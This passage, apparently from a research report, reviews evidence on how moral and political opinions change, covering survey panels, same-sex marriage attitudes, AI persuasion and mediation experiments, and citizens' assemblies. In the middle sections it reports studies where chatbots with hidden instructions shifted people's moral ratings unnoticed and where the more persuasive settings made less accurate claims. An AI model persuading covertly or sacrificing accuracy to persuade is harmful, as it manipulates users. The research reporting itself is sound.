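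Edelmann and colleagues also compared Americans with and without a university degree. On more than 80% of the General Social Survey questions, lasting change explained less of the variation among graduates than among non-graduates, though the gap was usually under two percentage points. University may settle people's views, or graduates may already have heard arguments that others hear later. If the second explanation is right, an AI moral adviser would probably do more for people who never went to university.

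For generational replacement to change attitudes, generations must also differ, and on broad values they may not. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, followed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from 2008 to 2019 and found few differences between cohorts.

All these panels record how much adults changed in response to the arguments and events they happened to encounter. They can't show how much adults could change with a patient, well-informed adviser. Experiments in which a chatbot's persuasion lasts for weeks are more relevant to that question. But most changed answers in the General Social Survey turned out to be temporary, which is a reason to ask whether the chatbot's effect would last for years.

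### Subjects that are hard to talk about

How much opinion shifts through people changing their minds, rather than through generations replacing each other, differs by subject. In *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) studied answers to 56 World Values Survey questions in eight countries from 1981 to 2020. They also asked 802 people in those countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide scored high in most of the countries.

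For each question, the researchers fitted one model that predicts a person's opinion from birth cohort alone and another that also lets each cohort's opinions change over time. They call the variation explained by the first model divided by the variation explained by the second τ. If τ is near 1, change within cohorts adds almost nothing and generational replacement explains the trend. Questions rated one standard deviation harder to discuss had a τ about 0.15 higher, and τ rose with difficulty in all eight countries. Overall, opinions on hard subjects changed about as much as opinions on easy ones.

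Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey call the effect small and suggest two explanations, which their study can't distinguish. Views on these subjects may be so central to how people see the world that people won't revise them. Or people may avoid the subject and never find out that their neighbours have doubts too. An AI adviser could do little about the first problem, but AI-assisted deliberation that showed people what others privately think might help with the second, as it might have done with footbinding. People may also hide their real views on these subjects from interviewers, so some who seem never to change their minds may just be giving the same public answer each time.

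### Same-sex marriage

Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage quickly. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) compared 483 attitude questions from the General Social Survey. Responses to the typical question changed by about 5 points between its first and last use. Support for same-sex marriage rose by more than 47 points, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, the largest change of any question.

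Kranjac and Wagmiller used an older question, on whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong, because it goes back to 1973. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% that year to 58.3% in 2018. The table gives their breakdown of this rise in percentage points. The parts don't add up exactly to the total because the method fits straight lines to a curved trend.

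| Period | Intracohort change | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Generational replacement raised acceptance throughout the period, by between a quarter and half a point a year. Until 1991, individuals were becoming less accepting at about the same rate, so overall acceptance barely changed. After that, individuals became more accepting too. Over the whole period, people changing their minds accounts for 58% of the rise and replacement for 37%. From 2002 to 2018, people changing their minds accounts for 79%. At its pace in those sixteen years, replacement alone would have taken about fifty years to produce the same rise.

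Other measures also show that people changed their minds, but they differ on how much. Rosenfeld cites Dawn Baunach's estimate that replacement accounts for less than half of the liberalisation. In Kiley and Vaisey's panels, answers to all six questions on gay rights showed lasting change, whereas support for legalising marijuana, which also rose quickly, rose mainly through replacement. Kranjac and Wagmiller's estimate of the change due to replacement over the whole period falls by 46% once they account for changes in the population's make-up, including education, religious attendance and politics.

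Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey's τ for the United States on whether homosexuality is justifiable is about 0.67, so birth cohort alone keeps two-thirds of the explained variation. This seems to point the other way, but τ measures how well a model predicts individual answers, and large differences between old and young keep it high even when every generation is changing its views. It is still 0.72 in an example they invented with both differences between generations and steady change within them.

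### Why opinion moved so fast

In 1991, 77% of Americans said gay sex was always wrong, and in 1993 only 66% did. People in their twenties, forties and sixties all began to disapprove less at the same time, which generational replacement can't explain. Rosenfeld connects the change to Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign, in which Clinton promised to let gay people serve in the military and included them by name in a televised speech about national unity. Clinton later signed laws that gay rights activists hated, but Rosenfeld argues that the campaign ended a period in which leading politicians had been uniformly hostile. When people have no experience of an issue, they tend to follow political leaders.

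The AIDS crisis pushed gay men to organise, which required many of them to come out. The share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 23% in 1985 to 67% in 2008. In Rosenfeld's model, which controls for party, region, generation and other traits, someone with a 35% chance of supporting same-sex marriage would have a 53% chance if they had such a friend.

Money does not explain the growth in support for gay rights. In the early 1990s, the main national groups opposing gay rights had more than ten times the income of the main groups in favor, and in 2010 the opposing groups still had about three times as much.

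The evidence for both causes is suggestive, as Rosenfeld says of Clinton's role. Many other things can coincide with a single election. Gay people were also more likely to come out to friends they expected to be sympathetic, and the statistical controls can't fully remove that bias. Rosenfeld notes that the rise in friendships came about 17 years before a similar rise in support for marriage, and suggests that the effect of contact spread slowly. But any two trends that rise at similar rates will match if one is shifted by enough years.

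Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest two more possible causes. One is that campaigners and the media began to present the issue as one of equal rights instead of religious morality. The other is that Massachusetts became the first state to legalise same-sex marriage, after a 2003 court ruling, which may have changed what people thought was normal. Acceptance rose faster afterwards, though that is indirect evidence.

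AI could probably have helped most with reframing the issue. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite experiments in which people became more accepting after reading arguments that gay rights need not be a religious question. AI could draft and test many such arguments in weeks. It would have had more trouble matching a president's authority, although an AI system that millions of people trusted might have some of that authority on subjects they knew little about.

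Contact is the hardest factor for AI to supply. People seem to have changed their minds because someone they already knew and liked turned out to be gay. AI can pass on a stranger's testimony, but it can't give the listener an existing relationship with that stranger. It might have made it safer for gay people to find each other and decide when to come out, though it could also have exposed them. This kind of contact has no equivalent for animals, because it depends on learning that someone you already know belongs to the group.

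The reform also depended on more than public opinion. The Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage to every state in 2015 by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the decision, held the seat only because the Senate had rejected Robert Bork in 1987, and Rosenfeld has little doubt that Bork would have voted the other way.

### Values across countries

Findings from the United States may not apply elsewhere. The World Values Survey polled 76 countries more than once between 1981 and 2022, in 406,185 interviews, and national averages drifted apart on 27 of 40 questions. The widest splits are on personal freedom. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution and 61% on euthanasia. Australians' average rating of divorce, on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while Pakistanis' rose from 0.10 to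 0.15. The share of people who thought obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Rising wealth does not explain all of this. Wealth per person grew by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Richer countries have more unusual values on average, but the link is strong in Europe and much weaker in Asia and Africa. The values of countries near each other have become more alike.

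Cheap books, films and internet access also reached much of the world in these decades, so wider access to arguments did not produce agreement. This gives some reason to doubt that AI would, although some governments restrict foreign media and many people prefer media from their own country. The divergence between countries might also be temporary. If one country begins a reform thirty years before another, their averages move apart and later come back together, as Britain's and Brazil's laws on slavery did. Most of the divergence came in the earlier rounds of the survey and it then levelled off, which is consistent with either a temporary or a lasting split.

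Later evidence on ordinary behaviour is more uniform. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) covers 150 norms of everyday behaviour and 25,422 people in 90 societies. Views on everyday manners may be converging on tolerance while views on sex, death and family authority are not.

### Longer lives

If AI speeds up medical research, it could also change how fast generations replace each other. *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research*, published in The Conversation, argues that if people routinely lived very long lives, societies would have to cut birth rates to avoid overpopulation, and the much slower turnover of generations could "impede moral advancement". The blog The Roots of Progress accepts that the old guard might never leave and that institutions could become rigid, but argues that curing ageing could still help progress,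 partly because a larger population would include more people to contribute to it.

How much longer lives would slow a shift in opinion depends heavily on births. In the example at the start of this section, replacing 1.5% of adults a year implies an adult life of about 67 years. If adult lives were twice as long, and births fell to keep the population the same size, only 0.75% of adults would be newcomers each year, and the 20-point shift would take 53 years instead of 27. If nobody died but as many young people came of age each year as before, the shift would take about 44 years, and there would be two-thirds more adults by the end.

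Those figures assume a sharp break between one generation and the next. Where each birth year is only slightly more favourable than the last, longer lives slow the change in opinion less. Once a population has settled into its new lifespan, its average birth year again rises by one year every year, so opinion moves as fast as it did before. But it trails further behind the young, by about 33 years if adult lives double. People in high office could trail further still, since they might stay for a century.

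Longer lifespans slow shifts in public opinion least when adults change their minds. Between 2002 and 2018, acceptance of same-sex relationships rose by about 1.3 points a year because people changed their minds, and by about 0.5 points a year because younger generations replaced older ones. Halving the rate of replacement would have slowed the rise by only about a seventh.

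## Experiments on AI, moral judgement and group deliberation

Experiments, unlike surveys, can show how people respond when a chatbot is used to persuade them or when AI helps a group to agree. Three possible results of these experiments are easy to confuse. People may change their minds, a group may reach agreement, or people may reason better about a question.

Moral learning is a narrower idea, which here means coming to hold a better-supported moral view because of reasons one has understood. One way to check for it is to ask whether the same method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. If so, the change in view depended on who instructed the chatbot and is not evidence about who was right.

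### Chatbots that shift moral ratings

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same wrong again. The chatbot had hidden instructions to shift the rating for four of the wrongs, and chatted about neutral topics for the other four, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

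The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings barely moved after the neutral chats. Twenty-six people became stricter about some wrongs and more lenient about others within the same hour. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice the persuasion, though this evidence is indirect.

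The sample was small and young, with an average age of 23. The chatbot also always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. To check for this drift, Teng and colleagues looked separately at high and low ratings in the neutral chats. Straight after the conversation, only the ratings the chatbot had argued about had moved, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings from the neutral chats fell, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed put. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets narrowed, so part of the change at two weeks would probably have happened anyway.

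The effect on punishment was weaker. Participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction after the conversation, but the overall effect was gone two weeks later. The chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, which may explain the difference. Still, ending a practice usually requires people to act against it, and judging an act worse did not reliably lead these participants to want more punishment.

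None of this shows whether people weighed the chatbot's reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested that more directly, using everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Participants said they trusted human advisers more, yet advice labelled as coming from an AI persuaded them just as well. Watching an AI give poor, off-topic advice beforehand did not make its later advice less persuasive. In the last experiment, the AI backed its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

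So people seem to reject obviously silly advice and follow the rest. Landes had earlier helped make the case for "inspiration machines", which lead users to see reasons for themselves. These experiments suggest that people treat ordinary chatbots more like authorities.

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the same measurement problem in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, been tired, or deferred to a confident speaker, and the score doesn't show which.

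The CONSIDER prototype is for issues so divisive that people avoid discussing them. It presents one user with a serious opposing case and lets the user decide whether to change their mind. The design follows John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons for engaging with opponents: they may be right, they may be partly right, and even if they are wrong, answering them keeps a belief from becoming "dead dogma". The paper on CONSIDER describes the design and its risks but contains no evidence yet that the tool works. The tool could also meet its own goal without changing anyone's opinion, in which case it would not shorten the time reforms take.

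### Persuasion on a large scale

The largest trials concern political opinions, which overlap with moral ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them to agree with one of 707 policy statements, some liberal and some conservative. On average, the conversation moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no conversation. It was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

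Researchers gave the models different persuasion strategies, and providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Telling the models to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them to "be as persuasive as you can". This weakens the case that AI could have sped up acceptance of gay rights by finding better ways to frame the issue. But a nine-minute chat is a poor test of framing, which may work through years of repetition by campaigners and the media.

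Fact-checking software, which the team tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and the more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other strategies but only 62% when told to rely on information. However, a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction, so the false claims seem to be a side effect rather than the source of the persuasion. More recent chatbots can be more accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of 12,681 claims passed a similar check, although the models and instructions were different.

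Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive AI and skilled people were. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Of the people who began on the opposing side, 48% switched sides after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

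AI's advantage seems to come from speed. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

At first sight this is encouraging for any reform that an informational constraint is holding up, since AI can deliver in minutes the kind of evidence that Thomas Clarkson spent years gathering about the slave trade. But Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people, and their data can't distinguish them:

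- Each new claim may add a little to the case.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.
- People may take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

People who responded in either of the first two ways would at least be weighing reasons, which moral learning requires. The third is closer to deference. Other results from the same experiments support the pessimistic reading. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, they may still be reasoning, but from whatever premises the chatbot supplies.

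Like the Hong Kong experiment, the political trials fail the check for moral learning, because the chatbots persuaded people toward whichever position the researchers assigned. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which AI talked people out of believing conspiracy theories and another in which it talked people into believing them. Both campaigners against a cruel practice and the people who profit from that practice could use such a tool.

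The participants in the contest with the debaters did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point to research in which labelling a message as AI-written made it no less persuasive. But telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them does reduce its influence, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. A campaign that is open about its purpose will therefore probably have smaller effects than these trials found.

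### From opinion to action

A reform needs people to act, and a changed opinion does not always lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people would sign a real petition. Across two studies, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI that tried to get them to sign. A signature counted only if they opened a separate website and submitted their name and email address.

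The conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second. One petition, "End suffering for mother pigs", came from the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, which makes this one of the few trials to touch on factory farming. The published effects combine all the petitions, but the researchers describe the first study's results as fairly consistent across petitions. A short chat can therefore probably get noticeably more people to sign a petition against the way farms keep pigs.

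Signing, however, takes only a minute and does not require anyone to give up pork. British families who owned no slaves could likewise sign against the slave trade while sacrificing almost nothing. The trial did not measure what people ate, and according to the paper, more demanding behaviour, including dieting, still needs testing.

The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, the correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was only 0.05, but with so few versions the true correlation could plausibly lie between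 about −0.5 and 0.5. The second study also found a weak correlation, but it compared only eight strategies.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This partly answers Bentham's Bulldog, who expects AI advice to fail on entrenched wrongs because people who accept the argument rarely act on it. The chatbot did get sympathetic people to act, but signing a petition required little of them.

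The effects on donations were less lasting. In the experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

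### How the Habermas Machine works

In all these trials one person talks to one chatbot. Group experiments test something closer to public deliberation, and the best known used a system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. It works like a mediator who talks to each side in a separate room, since the participants never speak to one another. Groups of about five take roughly 15 minutes over each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

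1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate "group statements".
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes in an election and passes on the best drafts. The counting rule ignores near-duplicates, so two almost identical drafts can't split the vote and let a less popular one win.
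5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a criticism of the winner.
7. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants rank those.
8. Finally, the participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and offered them a bonus for writing statements the others liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would do against an experienced negotiator. Participants also preferred the revised statement to the original in about two-thirds of cases.

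Group agreement also rose, by about eight points on average. Tessler and colleagues define it as the gap between the share of a group that agrees with a proposal and the share that disagrees, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority turns a 3–2 split into 4–1 and raises the score by 40 points, so an eight-point rise is equivalent to one person switching sides in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

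In a separate set of 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not change. This suggests that the shift in agreement came from mediation rather than from exposure to other people's views. But the human mediators seem to have produced a similar shift when their statements beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. AI's contribution would then be to make mediation cheap and fast.

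The machine's group statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. The researchers placed each text on a line from "agree" to "disagree" and calculated how much weight the group statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a matching weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, this rose to 0.36. People's own opinions still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

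The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the British population, over three weekly sessions. Support for cutting the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, so opinion did not move only to the left. Opinion on Brexit did not change. These sessions had no comparison group without the machine, and people might have shifted after any serious discussion.

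### What the agreement is worth

Much of the later work on the Habermas Machine has questioned its goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critics. Volpe argues that building a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should work out their views freely, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of target, training data and counting method each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls for AI to strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate, which is hard for a system that keeps people apart.

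Tessler and colleagues anticipate some of these criticisms. They say that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair summary without agreeing with all of it. They also concede that the machine does not check facts, so a group with ill-informed opinions may get an ill-informed statement.

For moral reform, the bigger limit is that the machine can only combine the opinions of the people taking part. Suppose it had mediated among Philadelphia Quakers in 1688. The four Germantown petitioners would have got a fair hearing, perhaps with slightly more weight than their numbers alone would give them. But the machine is designed to find a statement that most participants will endorse, and slave-owning was common among the leaders of their Yearly Meeting, so it might well have passed over a call for a ban. The result might have resembled the Meeting's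 mild advice of 1696 about slave imports, agreed eight years sooner but still without enslaved people taking part in the discussion.

More agreement is therefore not moral learning in itself, though it can be useful. When most people already oppose a practice but can't agree on what to do about it, a statement they all endorse might bring reform years sooner. But agreeing too early on a half-measure might delay reform by years.

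Discussion can also improve without changing opinions. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views in public, but neither changed their position on the policy. The greater tolerance might help campaigners who would otherwise be shouted down, but it would not show up as progress in an opinion poll.

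*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This could allow far more people to take part in some sense. However, a person whose representative has reached an agreement may never have heard the other side's case, and has no more reason than before to support the outcome or act on it.

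### Testing for better reasoning

Few of these experiments measure whether people reason better afterwards. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) comes closest. Among its 400 participants, those who held a reflective conversation with an AI scored higher on intellectual humility (roughly, a readiness to accept that one might be wrong) than the rest. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and it had not shrunk after two weeks. Humility may help people to learn, but it doesn't lead to any particular conclusion, and it might make an abolitionist campaign less.

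Evidence from factual questions is less encouraging. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news items more accurately while an AI was helping them, but their accuracy on new items without help fell over the four weeks of the study. Tiredness might explain part of the decline, since the unaided items came after the assisted ones. But the pattern is what we would expect if people were relying on the AI instead of learning from it.

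The same design would make a good test of moral learning. Researchers could have people discuss one practice with an AI, such as keeping hens in cages, and a month later ask them about another that raises the same issue, such as keeping pigs in crates. People who had understood the reasons should apply them to the pigs, while those who had only deferred to the AI should have changed their minds only about the hens. The test would be better still if half the participants got an AI adviser that argued badly, to see whether they could resist it.

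### From months to decades

Reform lags run to decades, and the longest follow-up here covers ten months. The table sets out how much of each effect was left.

| Experiment | What changed | Time passed | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral ratings | 2 weeks | All of it, before allowing for drift |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All of it |
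| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 trial | Political opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 contest, AI | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| The same contest, human persuaders | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 5%, too small to detect |
| The same contest, AI and fundraisers | Donations | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The trials that waited longer than two weeks found much smaller effects. In the 2026 contest, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, measured in 2,782 people who came back. The researchers had not planned this follow-up in advance, but they found no sign that AI's lead over the human persuaders was due to differences in who returned.

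How much of the effect would remain after twenty years depends on the shape of the decline, which two measurements can't establish. If the effect halves at regular intervals, a fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months means it halves about every three and a half months, and almost nothing would be left after three years. But about 60% of the effect in the 2025 trial disappeared in the first month, which suggests that it fades quickly at first and more slowly later. On a curve through both results, the effect shrinks to about 38% of its size with each tenfold increase in time, and half a point would remain after twenty years. This estimate is rough because the two trials used different models and issues, but on either curve a single conversation would have little effect after twenty years.

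If everyone had one persuasive conversation a year about the same practice, and each conversation shifted opinion by a lasting 1.9 points, opinion would move faster than it did on same-sex relationships between 2002 and 2018, when Americans changing their minds added about 1.3 points a year. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is an average on a 100-point scale and the second is a share of the population. It also assumes that the gains from repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question, and that nobody uses the same tools to defend the practice.

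The experiments also change one person at a time, so a participant who comes to doubt the case for cheap pork goes home to the same family, shops and laws. In Kiley and Vaisey's surveys, lasting changes were more common in habits that other people help sustain, such as churchgoing. A chatbot's effect might therefore last longest when it leads someone to join a group, because the group could keep giving them reasons after they had forgotten the conversation.

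## Citizens' assemblies and AI tools in real law-making

The experiments on AI mediation end with an opinion score or a group statement, but a reform still has to pass a legislature. Citizens' assemblies give some idea of how much good discussion helps at that stage. Their members, chosen by lot, hear experts, discuss an issue over several weekends and recommend what the law should be. The assemblies that preceded recent reforms in Ireland and France did not use AI to make their recommendations. If they brought reform sooner, AI that made such discussion cheaper might do the same for other issues.

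### Ireland's two referendums

Ireland's Constitutional Convention first met in December 2012, with 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In April 2013, 79% of its members voted to allow same-sex marriage. The government held a referendum on 22 May 2015, in which 62% of voters said yes, and Parliament passed the law that October.

An Irish Times poll in 2010, before the Convention met, found 67% in favour of same-sex marriage, so the Convention did not create the majority. It may have convinced politicians that the majority was real and would survive a long argument. If so, the obstacle it removed was a lack of information among legislators rather than the public.

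Abortion reform was harder in Ireland. Opponents of the Eighth Amendment organised against it in 1982, the year before voters added it to the constitution. It gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. The Citizens' Assembly, with 99 citizens and a judge, began considering abortion in November 2016. In April 2017, 87% of its members voted against keeping the amendment as it stood, and 64% voted to allow abortion on request, at least early in pregnancy. On 25 May 2018, 66% of voters chose repeal. The new abortion law passed that December, 36 years after the campaign began.

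On abortion, the Assembly went further than public opinion. An Irish Times poll in October 2016 found that about three-quarters of people wanted to change the ban, but 55% wanted abortion only in cases such as rape, and 19% wanted access like Britain's. The government still followed the Assembly and proposed abortion on request up to 12 weeks, and voters accepted it. The Assembly seems to have affected what the reform allowed, and perhaps saved campaigners a second fight to widen a narrower law. But voters who would have preferred the narrower law could not choose it, because the alternative on the ballot was the old ban.

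### France's convention on the end of life

France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, brought together 184 people chosen by lot to consider whether to change the law on the end of life. According to CESE's *La Convention citoyenne appelle à repenser le cadre d’accompagnement* (2023), 75.6% of those voting supported legal assisted dying and 23.2% opposed it. The members then adopted their final report with 92% in favour, which suggests that many who had opposed assisted dying still thought the report fair.

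CESE's *Convention Citoyenne fin de vie* (2023) records that President Emmanuel Macron received the convention's members the next day and promised a bill by the end of summer 2023. The law passed in July 2026.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Convention meets | December 2022 to April 2023 | 4 |
| Government prepares its bill | April 2023 to April 2024 | 12 |
| Parliament debates it | April to June 2024 | 2 |
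| No debate, after Macron dissolves the National Assembly | June 2024 to March 2025 | 9 |
| Parliament debates a new version | March 2025 to July 2026 | 16 |

Even an AI that did all the convention's work in a day would have saved only about four of these 43 months. Politics took up most of the rest. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the government's 2024 text became two bills after the dissolution. The National Assembly first adopted the part on assisted dying on 27 May 2025, according to the Sénat, France's upper house. The senators rejected it in January 2026 and again in May, then declined to continue the debate in July.

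France's National Assembly can eventually overrule the Senate, and it did so on 15 July, passing the assisted dying law by 291 votes to 241, according to Mehr Demokratie's *France legalises assisted dying following a citizens’ assembly* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld the law in August, but AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026) explains that nobody could use it until the government issued decrees setting up the procedure and a supervisory commission.

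French opinion had also moved long before the convention. The polling company Ifop (2023) has repeatedly asked whether the law should let doctors end the lives of people with unbearable, incurable illnesses who ask for it. The share answering "yes, absolutely" rose from 36% in 2010 to 54% in 2014 and then hardly changed. It was 51% both in February 2022, before the convention, and in June 2023, after it. In 2023, another 39% said yes in some cases.

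SFAP (2021), the French palliative-care society, which opposed the reform, pointed out that Ifop found 24% support for euthanasia in a poll for one campaign group and nearly 90% in a poll for another. The higher figure combined several answers, and the lower one appears to come from a question about people's priorities for their own last days. A series that repeats one question is still a fair guide to change over time, and this one shows almost none in the eight years before the convention.

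The convention's vote was also close to what the public wanted from it. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that in an October 2022 poll for a group that favours legalisation, 78% hoped the convention would recommend changing the law. The convention's influence shows more in the details. Among its members, 39.9% wanted patients to choose freely between assisted suicide and euthanasia by a doctor, while 28.2% wanted euthanasia only as an exception. Parliament chose the second, more cautious design.

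Parliament might even have acted sooner without a convention. In April 2021 a majority of MPs voted for the first article of an assisted dying bill, but a few opponents had filed about 3,000 amendments, and time ran out. The convention did not remove that institutional constraint. It may have committed the president to a bill of his own, but it also gave him a reason to wait until the convention finished.

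### Whether the laws would have come anyway

Leaders decide when to call an assembly and on what subject, and they have good reason to pick issues on which the public is ready for change. That makes it hard to tell what the assembly added. Legislatures have also made similar reforms without a national assembly. England and Wales legalised same-sex marriage in July 2013, and Spain legalised euthanasia in 2021. The comparisons are loose, because Ireland put same-sex marriage to a referendum and Britain didn't need one.

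Ireland allows a better comparison, between issues within one country. On the day of the marriage referendum, voters also considered lowering the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21, which the Convention had narrowly backed. They rejected it by 73% to 27%. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments on the family and care that grew out of a later assembly's work, with 68% and 74% voting against. The government had changed the assembly's proposed wording, so the assembly wasn't solely responsible for the defeats. But an assembly's approval clearly isn't enough by itself to persuade voters.

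An assembly also doesn't bind the politicians who called it. France's earlier convention on the climate made 149 recommendations in June 2020. Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but the 2021 climate law weakened or dropped many of them. In Jersey, a citizens' jury backed assisted dying by 78% in spring 2021, and Mehr Demokratie reports that the island's parliament passed a law only in February 2026. The gap between recommendation and law was 20 months for abortion in Ireland, 30 months for marriage there, 39 months for France's later convention and nearly five years in Jersey.

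A government could test the effect of assemblies by listing a dozen reforms with similar public support and choosing at random which ones go to an assembly. Without such a test, the most plausible reading is that assemblies help when a majority already supports a reform and politicians are nervous about acting on it. These cases provide very little evidence about reforms that most people still oppose, such as ending meat production.

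### What AI has done in public consultations

Governments have so far used AI mainly to collect and sort opinions. Taiwan pioneered this with its vTaiwan project, which from 2015 used Polis, an online platform where people post short statements and vote on one another's but cannot reply. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support across groups. An early discussion of the taxi company Uber led to new rules in 2016. By 2018 the project had covered 26 issues, and organisers said about 80% of them had led to some government action.

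Polis finds patterns in votes, a much simpler use of AI than writing or mediating. Taiwan went further in March 2024, when about 450 people chosen from replies to mass text messages discussed online scams in small video groups with automated facilitators. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that, among other things, required platforms to verify advertisers. Four months is fast, but hardly anyone openly defends scams, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly practices with supporters could be reformed.

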